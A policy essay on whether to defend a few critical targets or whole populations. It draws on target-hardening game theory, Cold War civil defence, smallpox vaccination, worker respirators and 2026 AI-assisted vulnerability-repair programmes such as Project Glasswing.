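After the attacks of 11 September 2001, economists and political scientists applied similar reasoning to terrorism, where the attacker can choose almost any target. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) analysed how a government should divide its resources in four settings.

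In the simplest setting, guarding one site does not protect any other, but the government still cannot consider each site separately. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) explains that extra protection at one site reduces the expected loss there but raises it at other sites, because the attacker becomes more likely to choose them. Powell's method is to make the attacker's best option as bad as possible.

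Suppose three sites are worth 10, 6 and 3 to the attacker, and any attack on an undefended site succeeds. The government should spend first on the site worth 10, until attacks there succeed only 60 percent of the time and the attacker expects to gain 6. It should then protect the top two sites together until the attacker expects to gain only 3 from attacking either one. It should spend on the last site only after that. This is close to Prim and Read's rule, with a ceiling on the attacker's expected gain that falls as the budget grows.

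Powell then lets the government spend money on border defence, intelligence or operations against the terrorists, which protect every site if they work. In the three-site example, halving the attacker's chance of success at the top site reduces the attacker's best option only from 10 to 6, because the attacker moves to the next site. Halving it at every site reduces the best option from 10 to 5. A shared measure can therefore be worth more than an equally effective local one, because it gives the attacker no reason to move.

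His third setting combines deliberate and natural threats, such as an engineered germ and an ordinary outbreak. A better hospital in one city may lead attackers to target another, but it does not divert natural outbreaks there. Spending against natural disease therefore has a benefit that attackers cannot cancel by switching targets, and a planner who considers only attackers will spend too little on it.

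Finally, Powell considers a government that does not know which targets the terrorists prefer. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson study this problem in more detail in *Choosing What to Protect* (2007). In their model, an attacker sees how well each site is defended and then attacks one.

### When to leave a site undefended

A government should sometimes leave a site undefended even though it might be attacked. Bier (2005), an earlier summary of the research under the same title, explains that this is most likely to be the right choice when the budget is small and the sites differ greatly in value. Spending too much on a minor site wastes money and can send the attacker to a more valuable one. The defender might gain by making a very secure minor site somewhat easier to attack.

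American anti-terrorism grants did not follow this advice. Bier reports that the law guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the main state grant money and divided about 40 percent of the total equally among states, regardless of size or risk. A separate programme for high-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. The list grew, much as the National Asset Database had, because no place had an incentive to say it was an unlikely target.

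Bier's result about large numbers of targets is a more serious challenge to population defence. If a country has N similar sites and the attacker will strike one of them, each site has a 1 in N chance of being the target. The cost of defending each site does not fall as N grows, so with enough sites it is best to defend none. Bier concludes that governments should concentrate on a few unusually attractive targets or make attacks more costly for the attacker.

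But this result depends on the attacker striking only once. If an attacker can strike all N sites, the threat to each site does not fall as N grows. If the Estonian paper is right that attackers can already run many tailored cyberattacks at once, Bier's argument does not justify leaving small targets out of cyber defence. It still applies to attacks that need scarce people or materials, such as truck bombings.

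The effort an attack takes also affects what hardening can achieve. In Bier's account, attackers do nothing if no target is worth the effort, so hardening can deter attacks that take moderate effort. When attacks take almost no effort, hardening is unlikely to deter them, and hardening one site mainly sends the attacker to another. AI that makes attacks easy could therefore reduce the value of hardening just as governments become more eager to pay for it. Even with a single target, the attacker's reaction is hard to predict, because a stronger defence can make an attacker either give up or try harder, as Zhuang and Bier (2007) found in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*.

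### When to publicise a defence

In their basic model, Bier and her co-authors find that the defender should publicise its defences. A defender can always announce the arrangement it would have chosen in secret, so it loses nothing by going first. It can often do better by choosing an arrangement that steers the attacker towards less valuable targets or discourages an attack.

This differs from preferential defence, which depends on secrecy, because the model assumes that protection can be bought in any amount and that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Interceptors come in whole units, and having one too few can be no better than having none. Bier gives the example of armed air marshals. A flight either has a marshal or does not, and there are too few marshals for every flight, so it makes sense to hide which flights have them.

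Bier describes other reasons for secrecy. Heavy protection can reveal which sites the defender values most. Decoys in a computer network work only if intruders cannot recognise them. Some hackers prefer well-defended systems for the challenge. And a government that has spent its money badly has good reason to conceal which important sites it left exposed.

For most infrastructure, a sensible compromise is to publicise that a site is well protected and keep the details secret.

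### What attackers did when targets became harder

There is good evidence that attackers respond to hardening. *Terrorism and game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) reports that after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists hijacked fewer aircraft and immediately turned to kidnapping. Mathews and Lowenberg cite several studies with similar findings, including one on better security at embassies.

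The study most relevant to selective defence is Brandt and Sandler (2010), which Mathews and Lowenberg also cite. It found that as governments protected officials and military sites more successfully, terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more often. People who want to protect the whole population have feared this result.

The evidence is stronger on the direction of the shift than on its size, because other things changed at the same time as security. In February 1973, for instance, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, so metal detectors may explain only part of the fall in hijackings. Substitution also does not prove that hardening failed. A kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of a full airliner, and Bier suggests that occasional small attacks could be a sign that a defence is working.

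Whether hardening a target is worthwhile depends on how the attacker responds. Bier imagines an expensive technology that makes buildings of more than 100 storeys impossible to attack. If terrorists choose buildings of 99 storeys instead, the technology benefits almost nobody except the owners of the tallest buildings, and public money would be better spent elsewhere.

AI might reduce substitution by letting attackers try every target at once. Attackers move from one target to another because they lack the time or people to attack both. If they could attack both, hardening a bank would not send them to a small shop, because they would already be attacking it. Selective defence would then do less harm to those it leaves out, but they would be in just as much danger. Criminals still need people for some tasks, such as laundering money, so their choice of victims will probably still matter to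 them.

### Where the values do not add up

Prim and Read's rule requires a value for each target and adds these values to get the total loss. This is a poor description of infrastructure. Suppose two power lines serve a city and either can carry the full load. Losing only one would cause no blackout, so a planner who values each line separately would defend neither, and an attacker could black out the city with two weapons.

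Suppose the targets in the earlier example are connected, so that each of the four plants supplies 25 towns, and a town without power counts as lost. Each plant is then worth 30 instead of 5. With a ceiling of 1, each plant needs 29 interceptors instead of four, and the country needs 125 instead of 25. As with a waterworks, defending the few plants protects everyone they supply. But if the towns had their own generators, the plants would again be worth only 5 each, so backup power for the population would reduce the number of interceptors each plant needs to four.

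Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, therefore value a whole system instead of its parts. Their most complete model has three steps:

1. The defender chooses which parts to harden with a limited budget.
2. The attacker sees the result and chooses the attack that does the most damage.
3. The operator runs whatever is left as well as possible.

The defender looks for the choice in step 1 that leads to the least damage after step 3. This can take a lot of computing, but it finds combinations, such as the two power lines, that a list of single sites misses.

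Brown and colleagues also explain why a ranked list of infrastructure can be misleading even if every site on it is important. A town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre. With two trucks, it might station one on each side of town and none in the centre. In the same way, the best set of ten sites to defend may not include every site in the best set of nine.

Prim and Read's ceiling limits the defender's loss per weapon whatever the attacker wants, but only if the defender values its own targets correctly. If terrorists prefer famous monuments to power plants, they still cannot destroy more than L of what the defender values with each weapon. But suppose one of the 100 towns has the only factory that makes a vital medicine, and is really worth 8. The attacker can then destroy 8 with a single weapon.

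Knowing what attackers want still helps the defender judge where an attack is likely. Mathews and Lowenberg find that a government that knows which of two targets a terrorist values more should give that target more security, even if the government values the other more. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, try to estimate terrorists' priorities from experts' rankings. That seems better than assuming attackers share the government's priorities, though experts can also be wrong. For many governments, the more urgent task is probably to find out what their own systems depend on.

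### When one fix covers every target

Choosing whether to protect a few targets or many is difficult mainly because each extra target costs extra money to protect. Shared defences weaken this link between cost and the number of targets, and a software fix is the clearest example.

Suppose the capital, the four plants and the 100 towns all use the same program, and attackers have found a flaw in it. Finding and repairing the flaw costs 100, and installing the fix costs 0.1 per site. Protecting only the capital and the plants costs 100.5, and protecting all 105 sites costs 110.5. Adding the towns costs only about 10 percent more because the government has to pay the 100 for the repair before it can protect any site. Attacks do not use up the fix, so the planner does not need a ceiling on the gain per attack for this flaw.

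Border defence and intelligence are less complete shared defences, because some attackers get past them and a rise in attacks can overload them. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) models the choice between hardening particular targets and buying protection that covers them all, for natural disasters as well as attacks.

The article *Counterterrorism*, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, points out that governments usually provide too few measures against terrorists themselves, because these measures benefit every potential target and each government hopes another will pay. Governments often build too many defences for particular sites, since those mostly benefit whoever builds them.

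The same thing can happen among owners within one country. Bier describes a "security race" in which each owner spends more to send attackers to a neighbour. In computer security, owners often spend too little instead, because protecting one machine can keep a virus from reaching others, whose owners can benefit without paying. A government that leaves security to individual owners can expect them to spend too much on measures that move attacks around and too little on fixes that help everybody, so public money is most useful for those fixes.

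Shared defence has limits. A fix closes one flaw, and attackers can look for another. Shared software can also give attackers a way into many networks at once, as happened with SolarWinds. Some fixes are expensive to install, for example when a factory has to stop production to update its machines or a hospital has to take a scanner out of use. In the example above, if installation cost 10 at each site instead of 0.1, protecting the capital and the plants would cost 150, while protecting everyone would cost 1,150. Where installation is this expensive, the government still has to decide whom to protect first.

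## Shelters, vaccines and respirators for vital workers or for everyone

When a defence is expensive to install, some people have to wait for it. In planning its civil defence against nuclear war, the Soviet Union put leaders first, essential workers second and everyone else third, according to the CIA's public assessment, *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978). The programme never faced a nuclear attack, but American analysts estimated what it might have achieved. Their estimates help to show whether a society can survive if only its leaders and essential workers have strong protection.

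### Leaders, then workers, then everyone else

About 110,000 people counted as leaders: some 5,000 national or republic officials, 63,000 regional and city officials, 40,000 civil defence staff and 2,000 managers of important plants. Hardened command posts probably had room for nearly all of them. But a direct attack could have destroyed any of the fixed shelters the CIA had found, and the agency assumed that the top leaders had somewhere else to go.

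Essential workers had much less protection. Shelters at key plants could hold 12 to 24 percent of the workforce, and the higher figure assumes only half a square metre per person. If half the workers left the city between shifts, the shelters could hold 24 to 48 percent of those who stayed. Blast shelters had room for 10 to 20 percent of all city dwellers, including these workers. The rest would have to leave for the countryside by bus or train or on foot.

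The CIA simulated an American retaliatory attack on Soviet military and economic targets. With a few hours' warning or less, the Soviet Union would have suffered well over 100 million casualties, more than half of them deaths. Two or three days' warning could have cut the total by more than half, mainly because people would have left the cities. With a week or more, the total might have fallen to the low tens of millions. The leaders' survival depended much less on warning, because many of their shelters were near their offices. Most other people depended on evacuation, which needed days of warning, and the CIA found no evidence that any large city had practised it by moving its residents.

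A government that promises to protect its core first and everyone else later may never protect everyone else, as the Soviet shelter program suggests. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986), a secret update, estimated that the government most wanted to protect 179,000 officials, and described a huge system of deep shelters under Moscow, linked by special subway lines. In 1978 the agency had expected shelters to hold 15 to 30 percent of city dwellers by 1985. The 1986 report estimated 11.2 percent for 1984 and forecast 11.5 percent for 1994. The two reports covered different sets of cities, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But at the rate forecast in 1986, it would take almost 3,000 years to provide shelter for every city dweller.

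### Workers without factories

The Soviet programme protected people much better than it protected their workplaces. The government often built new plants next to old ones and did little to harden either. Many sheltered workers would therefore have survived an attack that destroyed their factories. The CIA thought that stocks of oil and coal might last about a month, that doctors could not cope with the injured, and that distributing food and fuel would be a critical problem. The agency did not assess whether the economy could recover in the long run.

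In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, mostly described a sharp disagreement among American experts on the subject. Boeing estimated that an American attack would kill about 27 percent of the Soviet population if city dwellers walked for a day into the countryside and dug no shelters, and about 4 percent if they dug simple ones. Tests had shown that American families could build an adequate fallout shelter in 24 to 36 hours if given tools and instructions. The government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) replied that the United States could aim its reserve weapons at the evacuees and kill 70 to 85 million people.

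Both estimates could be right because they assume attackers with different aims. Boeing's figures suggest that a cheap measure for everyone could have saved more lives than the blast shelters if the attacker was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

The experts also disagreed about industry. Boeing thought that packing earth around machines could allow early repairs, but ACDA called hardening buildings above ground futile. The Office of Technology Assessment judged it virtually impossible to save a factory from a weapon aimed directly at it. ACDA also doubted that the Soviet Union could support all its evacuees and injured after an attack. If these doubts were right, neither protecting workers nor protecting everybody would have kept Soviet society running, because the survivors would have lost much of the industry they depended on.

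### A shelter in every new building

Switzerland set out to shelter everyone. A 1963 law required people who put up new buildings to include a shelter or pay towards a public one. By 2006 the country had about 8.6 million shelter places, more than one for each resident. They cost about 11.8 billion francs, or roughly 1,400 francs each, and property owners paid much of this over four decades.

Finland also requires shelters in larger new buildings. Its interior ministry counts about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million of the country's 5.6 million people. The shortfall is mainly because the rules exempt detached houses. Owners use the shelters for storage in peacetime and must be able to clear them within 72 hours, so even this kind of population defence benefits from some warning.

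The United States considered a similar policy in 1961, when President Kennedy proposed fallout shelters for the whole population. The government would survey and stock suitable basements, subsidise shelters in new buildings and build separate ones where necessary. Only the survey and stocking went ahead. By the late 1970s the country had identified more than enough shelter places for everybody, but the Office of Technology Assessment reported that nobody considered American civil defence effective. The food and other supplies had passed their shelf life, and people cannot stay for long in a shelter without water. This poor result is unsurprising, since the Pentagon's 1964 study had priced 70 million such places at $70 million, or one dollar per person.

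The Swiss method is affordable because builders add each shelter while they are already digging the building's foundations. But a rule for new buildings protects only a few more people each year, so it is of little use to a government that expects a new kind of attack within five years.

### Why health workers refused a vaccine

A pandemic doesn't damage power stations or factories, so surviving workers could in principle keep them running. Protecting a core of workers therefore makes more sense against a pandemic than against nuclear war. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) name AI among the advances that are giving more people the ability to work with dangerous pathogens.

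The United States tried to protect such a core in 2003. In December 2002, as war with Iraq approached, President George W. Bush had announced a smallpox vaccination programme. It was to begin with about 500,000 volunteers, mainly hospital and public health workers who would treat and trace the first patients, and then extend to up to 10 million other health and emergency workers. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States*, a comment on conflicting reports about the programme, cites an official total of 38,004 civilians vaccinated by 25 July 2003. A year later the total was 39,579, about 8 percent of the first target. The highest count the comment mentions is 64,600, or about 13 percent of that target.

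The vaccine contained a live virus and had in the past killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time. Some of the newly vaccinated developed heart inflammation, and a few died of heart attacks, though doctors could not show that the vaccine was responsible. Congress did not pass a compensation law until April, after American troops had taken Baghdad. The troops never found any smallpox.

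Health workers who refused the smallpox vaccine were often being reasonable. In *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), Martin Meltzer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calculated that a health worker should accept the vaccine before an attack only if two conditions were met. The chance of an attack that caused 1,000 initial cases had to be above 1 in 1,000, and the worker's own chance of contact with an infectious patient had to be above 1 in 100.

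The case for vaccinating the general public was weaker still. Even if such an attack had a one in ten chance of happening, the chance that a particular American would be among the first 1,000 cases was 1 in 2.8 million. Meltzer found that the risk of serious harm from the vaccine was greater than the risk of smallpox. It would therefore have been wise to vaccinate only a few people in advance, even if the government had had enough vaccine for everyone. This makes smallpox vaccination an unusual case for selective defence, because respirators and shelters do not pose a similar risk to the people who use them.

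The armed forces had far less trouble because they could order people to take the vaccine. By January 2005 they had vaccinated 730,580 people, more than 18 times the official civilian total. A government that plans to rely on civilian workers has to persuade them, which is hard when they must take a risk now to guard against a danger they have never seen.

People are most willing to accept protection during an outbreak, which is also when supplies are most likely to run short. In 1947, after three cases of smallpox appeared in New York City, officials urged residents to renew their vaccinations, and millions quickly did. But newspapers of the time also described shortages, pushing and deceit (Sepkowitz, 2004, *The 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Campaign in New York City, Revisited*).

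### Vaccinating a city or a ring of contacts

Once an outbreak has begun, a government can vaccinate everybody in the area or only the people around each patient. The second method, ring vaccination, requires health workers to find those people quickly, because the smallpox vaccine works best within a few days of exposure. *Estimating the medical capacity required to administer mass prophylaxis*, a 2019 study of a hypothetical smallpox outbreak in Korea, notes that one patient infects 3.5 to 7 others on average where nobody is immune. It reports that past campaigns used anywhere from one to 70,000 vaccinations per case, so a ring can include nearly as many people as a city.

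Edward Kaplan, David Craft and Lawrence Wein (2002), in *Emergency response to a smallpox attack*, made a strong case for vaccinating everybody. They modelled an attack that infected 1,000 people in a city of 10 million. Mass vaccination held deaths to about 560, while tracing and vaccinating contacts led to about 110,000. Tracing did badly because the model had a limited number of health workers. As cases multiplied, contacts queued until the vaccine could no longer help them.

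Elizabeth Halloran and colleagues (2002), in *Containing Bioterrorist Smallpox*, simulated communities of 2,000 people who mixed mainly at home, at school and in their neighbourhoods. They too found that prompt mass vaccination worked better than vaccinating only the contacts of infected people if nobody had any immunity. But vaccinating contacts prevented more cases per dose, and it did relatively better if older adults still had some protection from childhood vaccination.

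The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a strategy by how much vaccine it uses or by how quickly it can stop the disease. Ring vaccination makes better use of scarce vaccine, and scarcity was a serious concern when the scenario *Smallpox* appeared in 1999. In that fictional attack, members of Congress demand vaccination for a whole city, which would use up the entire civilian supply. If there is enough vaccine for everyone, the main question is whether health workers can trace contacts faster than the disease spreads. They probably could after a small release in one city. Releases in 20 cities at once would make tracing much harder and the case for mass vaccination much stronger.

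None of this helps against a new germ, for which people would at first have to rely on equipment such as respirators.

### Respirators and clean air for 16 million workers

Patel and colleagues ask what equipment could protect the United States in three severe scenarios. Some of their recommendations cover far more people than others.

| Scenario | What makes it hard to stop | Main recommendation | Who benefits directly |
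|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | The germ spreads before anyone can make a vaccine | A reusable respirator for each vital worker, and cleaner air in their workplaces | Vital workers |
| Silent | The germ infects much of the population before anyone looks ill | Daily genetic sequencing of waste from ten large airports and of nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers | Everyone, through earlier warning |
| Saturating | The germ multiplies and persists in the environment | Prototypes of shelters with filtered air, and research on fully sealed suits | Whoever has a shelter or a suit |

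The fast scenario most clearly tests whether protecting a core of vital workers is enough. The researchers assume that the country has 16 million vital workers, that every infection is fatal and that cases double every 3.43 days, as they did in China's Hubei province after the first lockdown in 2020. Starting from one case, half of the 16 million would be infected after about 23 doublings, or 79 days. Even on an optimistic estimate, a vaccine would arrive 130 days after the first death. By the same formula, an attacker who infected 1,000 workers at the start would shorten the 79 days to about 45.

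The researchers then calculate how much protection the most exposed workers would need:

1. An infected person breathes out 10,000 infectious particles an hour, and one particle is enough to infect someone else. These values are close to the worst that doctors have seen in any disease.
2. A rescue worker spends 100 hours in crowded rooms with one infected person for every 10 cubic metres, breathing one cubic metre of air an hour.
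3. If cleaning or ventilation replaced the equivalent of all the air once an hour, an unprotected worker would inhale about 100,000 particles over those 100 hours.
4. A good rubber respirator cuts what its wearer inhales by a factor of 200. If it also filters the air that the wearer breathes out, an infected colleague's respirator cuts the particles in the room by another factor of 200. Together they reduce the dose 40,000-fold, to 2.5 particles.
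5. Cleaning the air 2.5 times an hour brings the dose down to one.

The calculation shows why respirators should filter in both directions. Many existing models let breath out through an open valve. If all the workers wore those, the air would need cleaning 500 times an hour instead of 2.5.

The calculation also depends heavily on fit. American safety regulators credit this kind of respirator with a factor of only 10, to allow for people who get a poor seal. With a factor of 10 in each direction, the air would need cleaning 1,000 times an hour, which is impossible in practice. Even at an average dose of one particle, about 63 percent of workers would inhale at least one if particles reach people at random. Few jobs would be as dangerous as the one in the calculation, but the most exposed workers would probably need fan-powered hoods.

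The plan is cheap for everyone else on the list. Buying 16 million respirators within a year would cost about $800 million, and 10 million portable air filters would cost another $1 billion. Spreading the purchases over three to five years would halve both costs, because manufacturers would not need to expand so quickly. These estimates exclude the cost of storing the equipment and replacing expired filters.

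At the lower price of $25, a respirator for each of the 340 million people in the United States would cost $8.5 billion. That is less than the $9.4 billion Senate appropriators approved for the Golden Dome missile shield for 2027 alone. Small children could not use these respirators, and factories would need years to make so many. But the cost per person does not rise as more people are covered, as it does when missile defense is extended to more cities. The main reason to start with vital workers is that they have to leave home.

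A low price also makes it less important to decide exactly who is vital. RAND's *Personal Protective Equipment Prioritization and Demand* (2026) estimates that 5.3 million to 85.7 million workers would need protective equipment, depending on which industries and levels of risk planners include. Respirators for the largest group would cost about $2.1 billion at $25 each. A government might find it easier to buy that many than to agree on a shorter list.

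### Eleven days of masks

The United States has mostly stockpiled disposable masks instead, and these would last its 50 million essential workers only about 11 days. New production would extend that by about a day, even if factories reached their maximum emergency output on the first day. According to an industry association cited in Textile World's *AMMA* (2026), its members can make about 435 million N95 masks a year and up to 1.5 billion in an emergency. The emergency rate is about 4 million a day, or 8 percent of what the workers would use.

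One reusable respirator can last a worker for thousands of shifts. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that stockpiling them takes about 1.5 percent of the warehouse space needed for an equivalent supply of disposable masks, and would cost employers around $3 per worker per year. Its plan for the next administration therefore proposed that critical employers who receive federal preparedness money should keep one for each critical worker. The White House's pandemic preparedness office was to coordinate the rule, but officials paused that office's operations in June 2025, according to HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop ‘Biodefense’ and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026).

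Responsibility for ordinary supplies is also moving away from the federal government. In September 2026 ASPR, the agency that runs the national stockpile, said it gives priority to specialised medicines and equipment that are hard to buy commercially. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) says that states, tribes, territories and some cities should be the main source of commercially available supplies early in an emergency. They have no dedicated federal money for this. This division makes sense in principle because local stocks can reach people faster. But a poor state may buy very little, even if a power station there supplies several other states.

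Stockpiles also shrink after a crisis. Emory University, in Georgia, bought protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic and later had large amounts nearing expiry. By 2025 it had given away about 1,000 pallets worth $10.5 million, according to *Emory’s surplus PPE distribution supports global, local and sustainable stewardship* (2026). Donating the equipment to clinics and schools avoided waste but still reduced the stockpile. Rubber respirators lessen this problem but don't eliminate it, because their facepieces last five to ten years in storage and their filters two to five.

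### How one shortage causes another

No sector can keep running for long if only its own workers are protected. Patel and colleagues give the example of food. Farmers need fertiliser to grow enough of it, fertiliser plants need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel companies need pipelines and vehicles. The transport network needs working telephones and police. Protecting farmers but not pipeline crews may therefore still leave people short of food.

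Some vital services depend on very few people. Mulhall and colleagues report that control-room operators in the energy industry work close together, so one infection can send a whole shift into quarantine. An energy company could run out of operators within a few weeks. Nuclear plants, which supply about 65 percent of France's electricity, need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, and each refuelling brings hundreds of specialists together at one site.

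COVID-19 caused milder versions of these failures. A third of American water utilities had staff shortages that affected their work, and meat processing fell by as much as 40 percent. The country still had food and water. But COVID-19 killed a much smaller share of the people it infected than Ebola does, so we can infer little from it about a pandemic that terrified the workforce.

When utilities fail, disease can also spread through the public to vital workers. Mulhall and colleagues describe a loop in which households that lose water or power find it harder to wash and to stay at home. More people then fall ill, including vital workers, which leaves the utilities with fewer staff to restore the supply. They cite an estimate that a complete ban on disconnecting customers during COVID-19 could have cut infections by 9 percent and deaths by 15 percent. Keeping the water on in poor households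 therefore helps protect waterworks staff as well as the general population.

### Workers have families

Patel and colleagues assume that vital workers miss work only through illness or death, though they acknowledge that in a real event many would probably stay home out of fear or to look after relatives. They aim to keep at least half of the workforce free of infection. But if a quarter of workers stayed home, half the workforce would be absent once a third of the others fell ill.

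Surveys suggest that a quarter could be too low. Kristine Qureshi and colleagues (2005) asked 6,428 health workers in and around New York City whether they would report for duty in various disasters. Only 48 percent said they would be willing to during an outbreak of SARS, a dangerous respiratory disease, and 61 percent during a smallpox epidemic, compared with 80 percent during a severe snowstorm. The main reason workers were unwilling was fear for their families and themselves.

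Robyn Gershon and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,103 essential workers, including police officers and ambulance crews, about an influenza pandemic. Only about half said they would be both able and willing to work. Workers whose employers had arranged respirators and vaccination were more likely to say this, so these protections may improve attendance as well as health.

People do not always act as they say they will in surveys. Most health workers came to work during COVID-19, often with poor equipment, and farm labour shortages in the United States were only about 2 percent. But many people learned fairly early that COVID-19 was unlikely to kill a healthy adult of working age. The Department of Homeland Security's pandemic plan projects that absence from all causes would reach 40 percent in an extreme pandemic, which seems a reasonable figure to prepare for.

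One answer is to house vital workers where they work. During COVID-19, some crews at water plants, power grid control centres and factories lived on site for about a month while their replacements quarantined at home. This stops infection from passing between the workplace and the family. But it also separates workers from their families at a frightening time, and they may refuse unless they know that somebody is looking after those at home. Living on site can even spread disease if the housing is bad, as happened among migrant farm workers in crowded quarters.

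The other answer is to protect the families too. American households have about 2.5 people on average, so protecting 16 million workers and everyone they live with would take at most 40 million respirators. At $25 each, those would cost up to $1 billion, compared with $400 million for the workers alone. The families would also need food, water and medicine delivered to their homes, as would the delivery workers' families. If the number of vital workers is closer to 85.7 million, including their households could raise the total to as many as 214 million people, more than 60 percent of the population.

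## Securing critical software first, or every exposed system

Giving respirators to more people costs more, but a software supplier can send one repair to every machine that runs its program. Helping the few organisations that write the most widely used code might therefore protect a whole population. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI tried roughly this in 2026, and their efforts are a useful test of selective defence.

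### About 200 organisations go first

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, the first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software that anyone may use and improve. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source groups.

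The model soon found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in a video program that automated tests had run five million times. By late May the count of serious flaws had passed ten thousand, and most of the 50 or so partners had each found hundreds of them. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

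In June about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries joined. They included companies in power, water, health care and communications, but Anthropic says many were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* notes that Anthropic did not name the new members.

OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, gives defenders a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Anti-Abuse (2026). Both companies require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access that qualified security teams can apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Defenders no longer have to wait for Anthropic to choose them, but they need to know about the programme and have a security team.

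### One repair for hundreds of millions of people

The web browser Firefox shows how helping one organisation can protect many people. Its maker, Mozilla, was testing Mythos that spring. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users got these fixes without doing anything. Anthropic says a single earlier release gave hundreds of millions of people fixes for flaws that another of its models had found.

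With a shared defence like this, someone checking a bank balance at home gets the same software fix as a minister. It therefore makes sense to choose partners by how many people depend on their code, as Anthropic did, even if the partners are rich companies that could protect themselves.

Some shared software is harder to update. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use to secure their connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The developers of wolfSSL have repaired it, and that single repair can still protect billions of devices, but only after thousands of other people act. Many device makers will have to put the new version into their products, and some owners will then have to install it.

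### A queue that could last for years

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were serious. If the other flaws rated serious are similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws.

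Users received repairs for very few of these flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75. The company said it was too early to expect many more repairs, since maintainers normally get 90 days, but admitted it was adding to the load on an overworked system. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, though that figure presumably excludes those not yet repaired.

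The numbers had not improved much by September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted 26,153 findings. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

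The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about the lack of detail. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and called it a big problem that Anthropic expected people to take its word. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because attackers could use them, but this does not explain why its totals disagree.

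Even the higher count, 421 repairs in about five months, comes to roughly 85 a month. At that rate it would take almost four years to repair the 3,900 serious flaws, and longer if some of the 421 were minor. The pace may well rise, and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. But even at five times that rate, the repairs would take about nine months.

These figures exclude the partners' repairs to their own products, which went much faster. Mozilla alone fixed as many bugs in April as Anthropic's dashboard shows fixed across all the open-source projects in five months. Businesses using Claude Security, a product based on a publicly available model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic thinks they were faster mainly because they were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. So the programme did most for organisations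 with engineers to spare, and a model that is better at finding flaws does little for volunteers who already have a long list to fix.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company began offering open-source projects free security scans with suggested fixes, and started a programme to send engineers to people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks.

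### How long the head start lasted

The queue would matter less if defenders had years to work through it, but their head start lasts only until attackers have equally good AI. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

Open-weight models are the ones to watch. Anyone can download them, alter them, remove their safeguards and run them on a private computer. Their makers cannot see who uses them or withdraw them later. The leading open-weight models come from China, and several groups have measured how far they trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the company that owns them.

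Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed one of the same models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on an index of cyber ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran its own tests of a newer Chinese model.

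| Source | Open model and release date | Closed models with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks; Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
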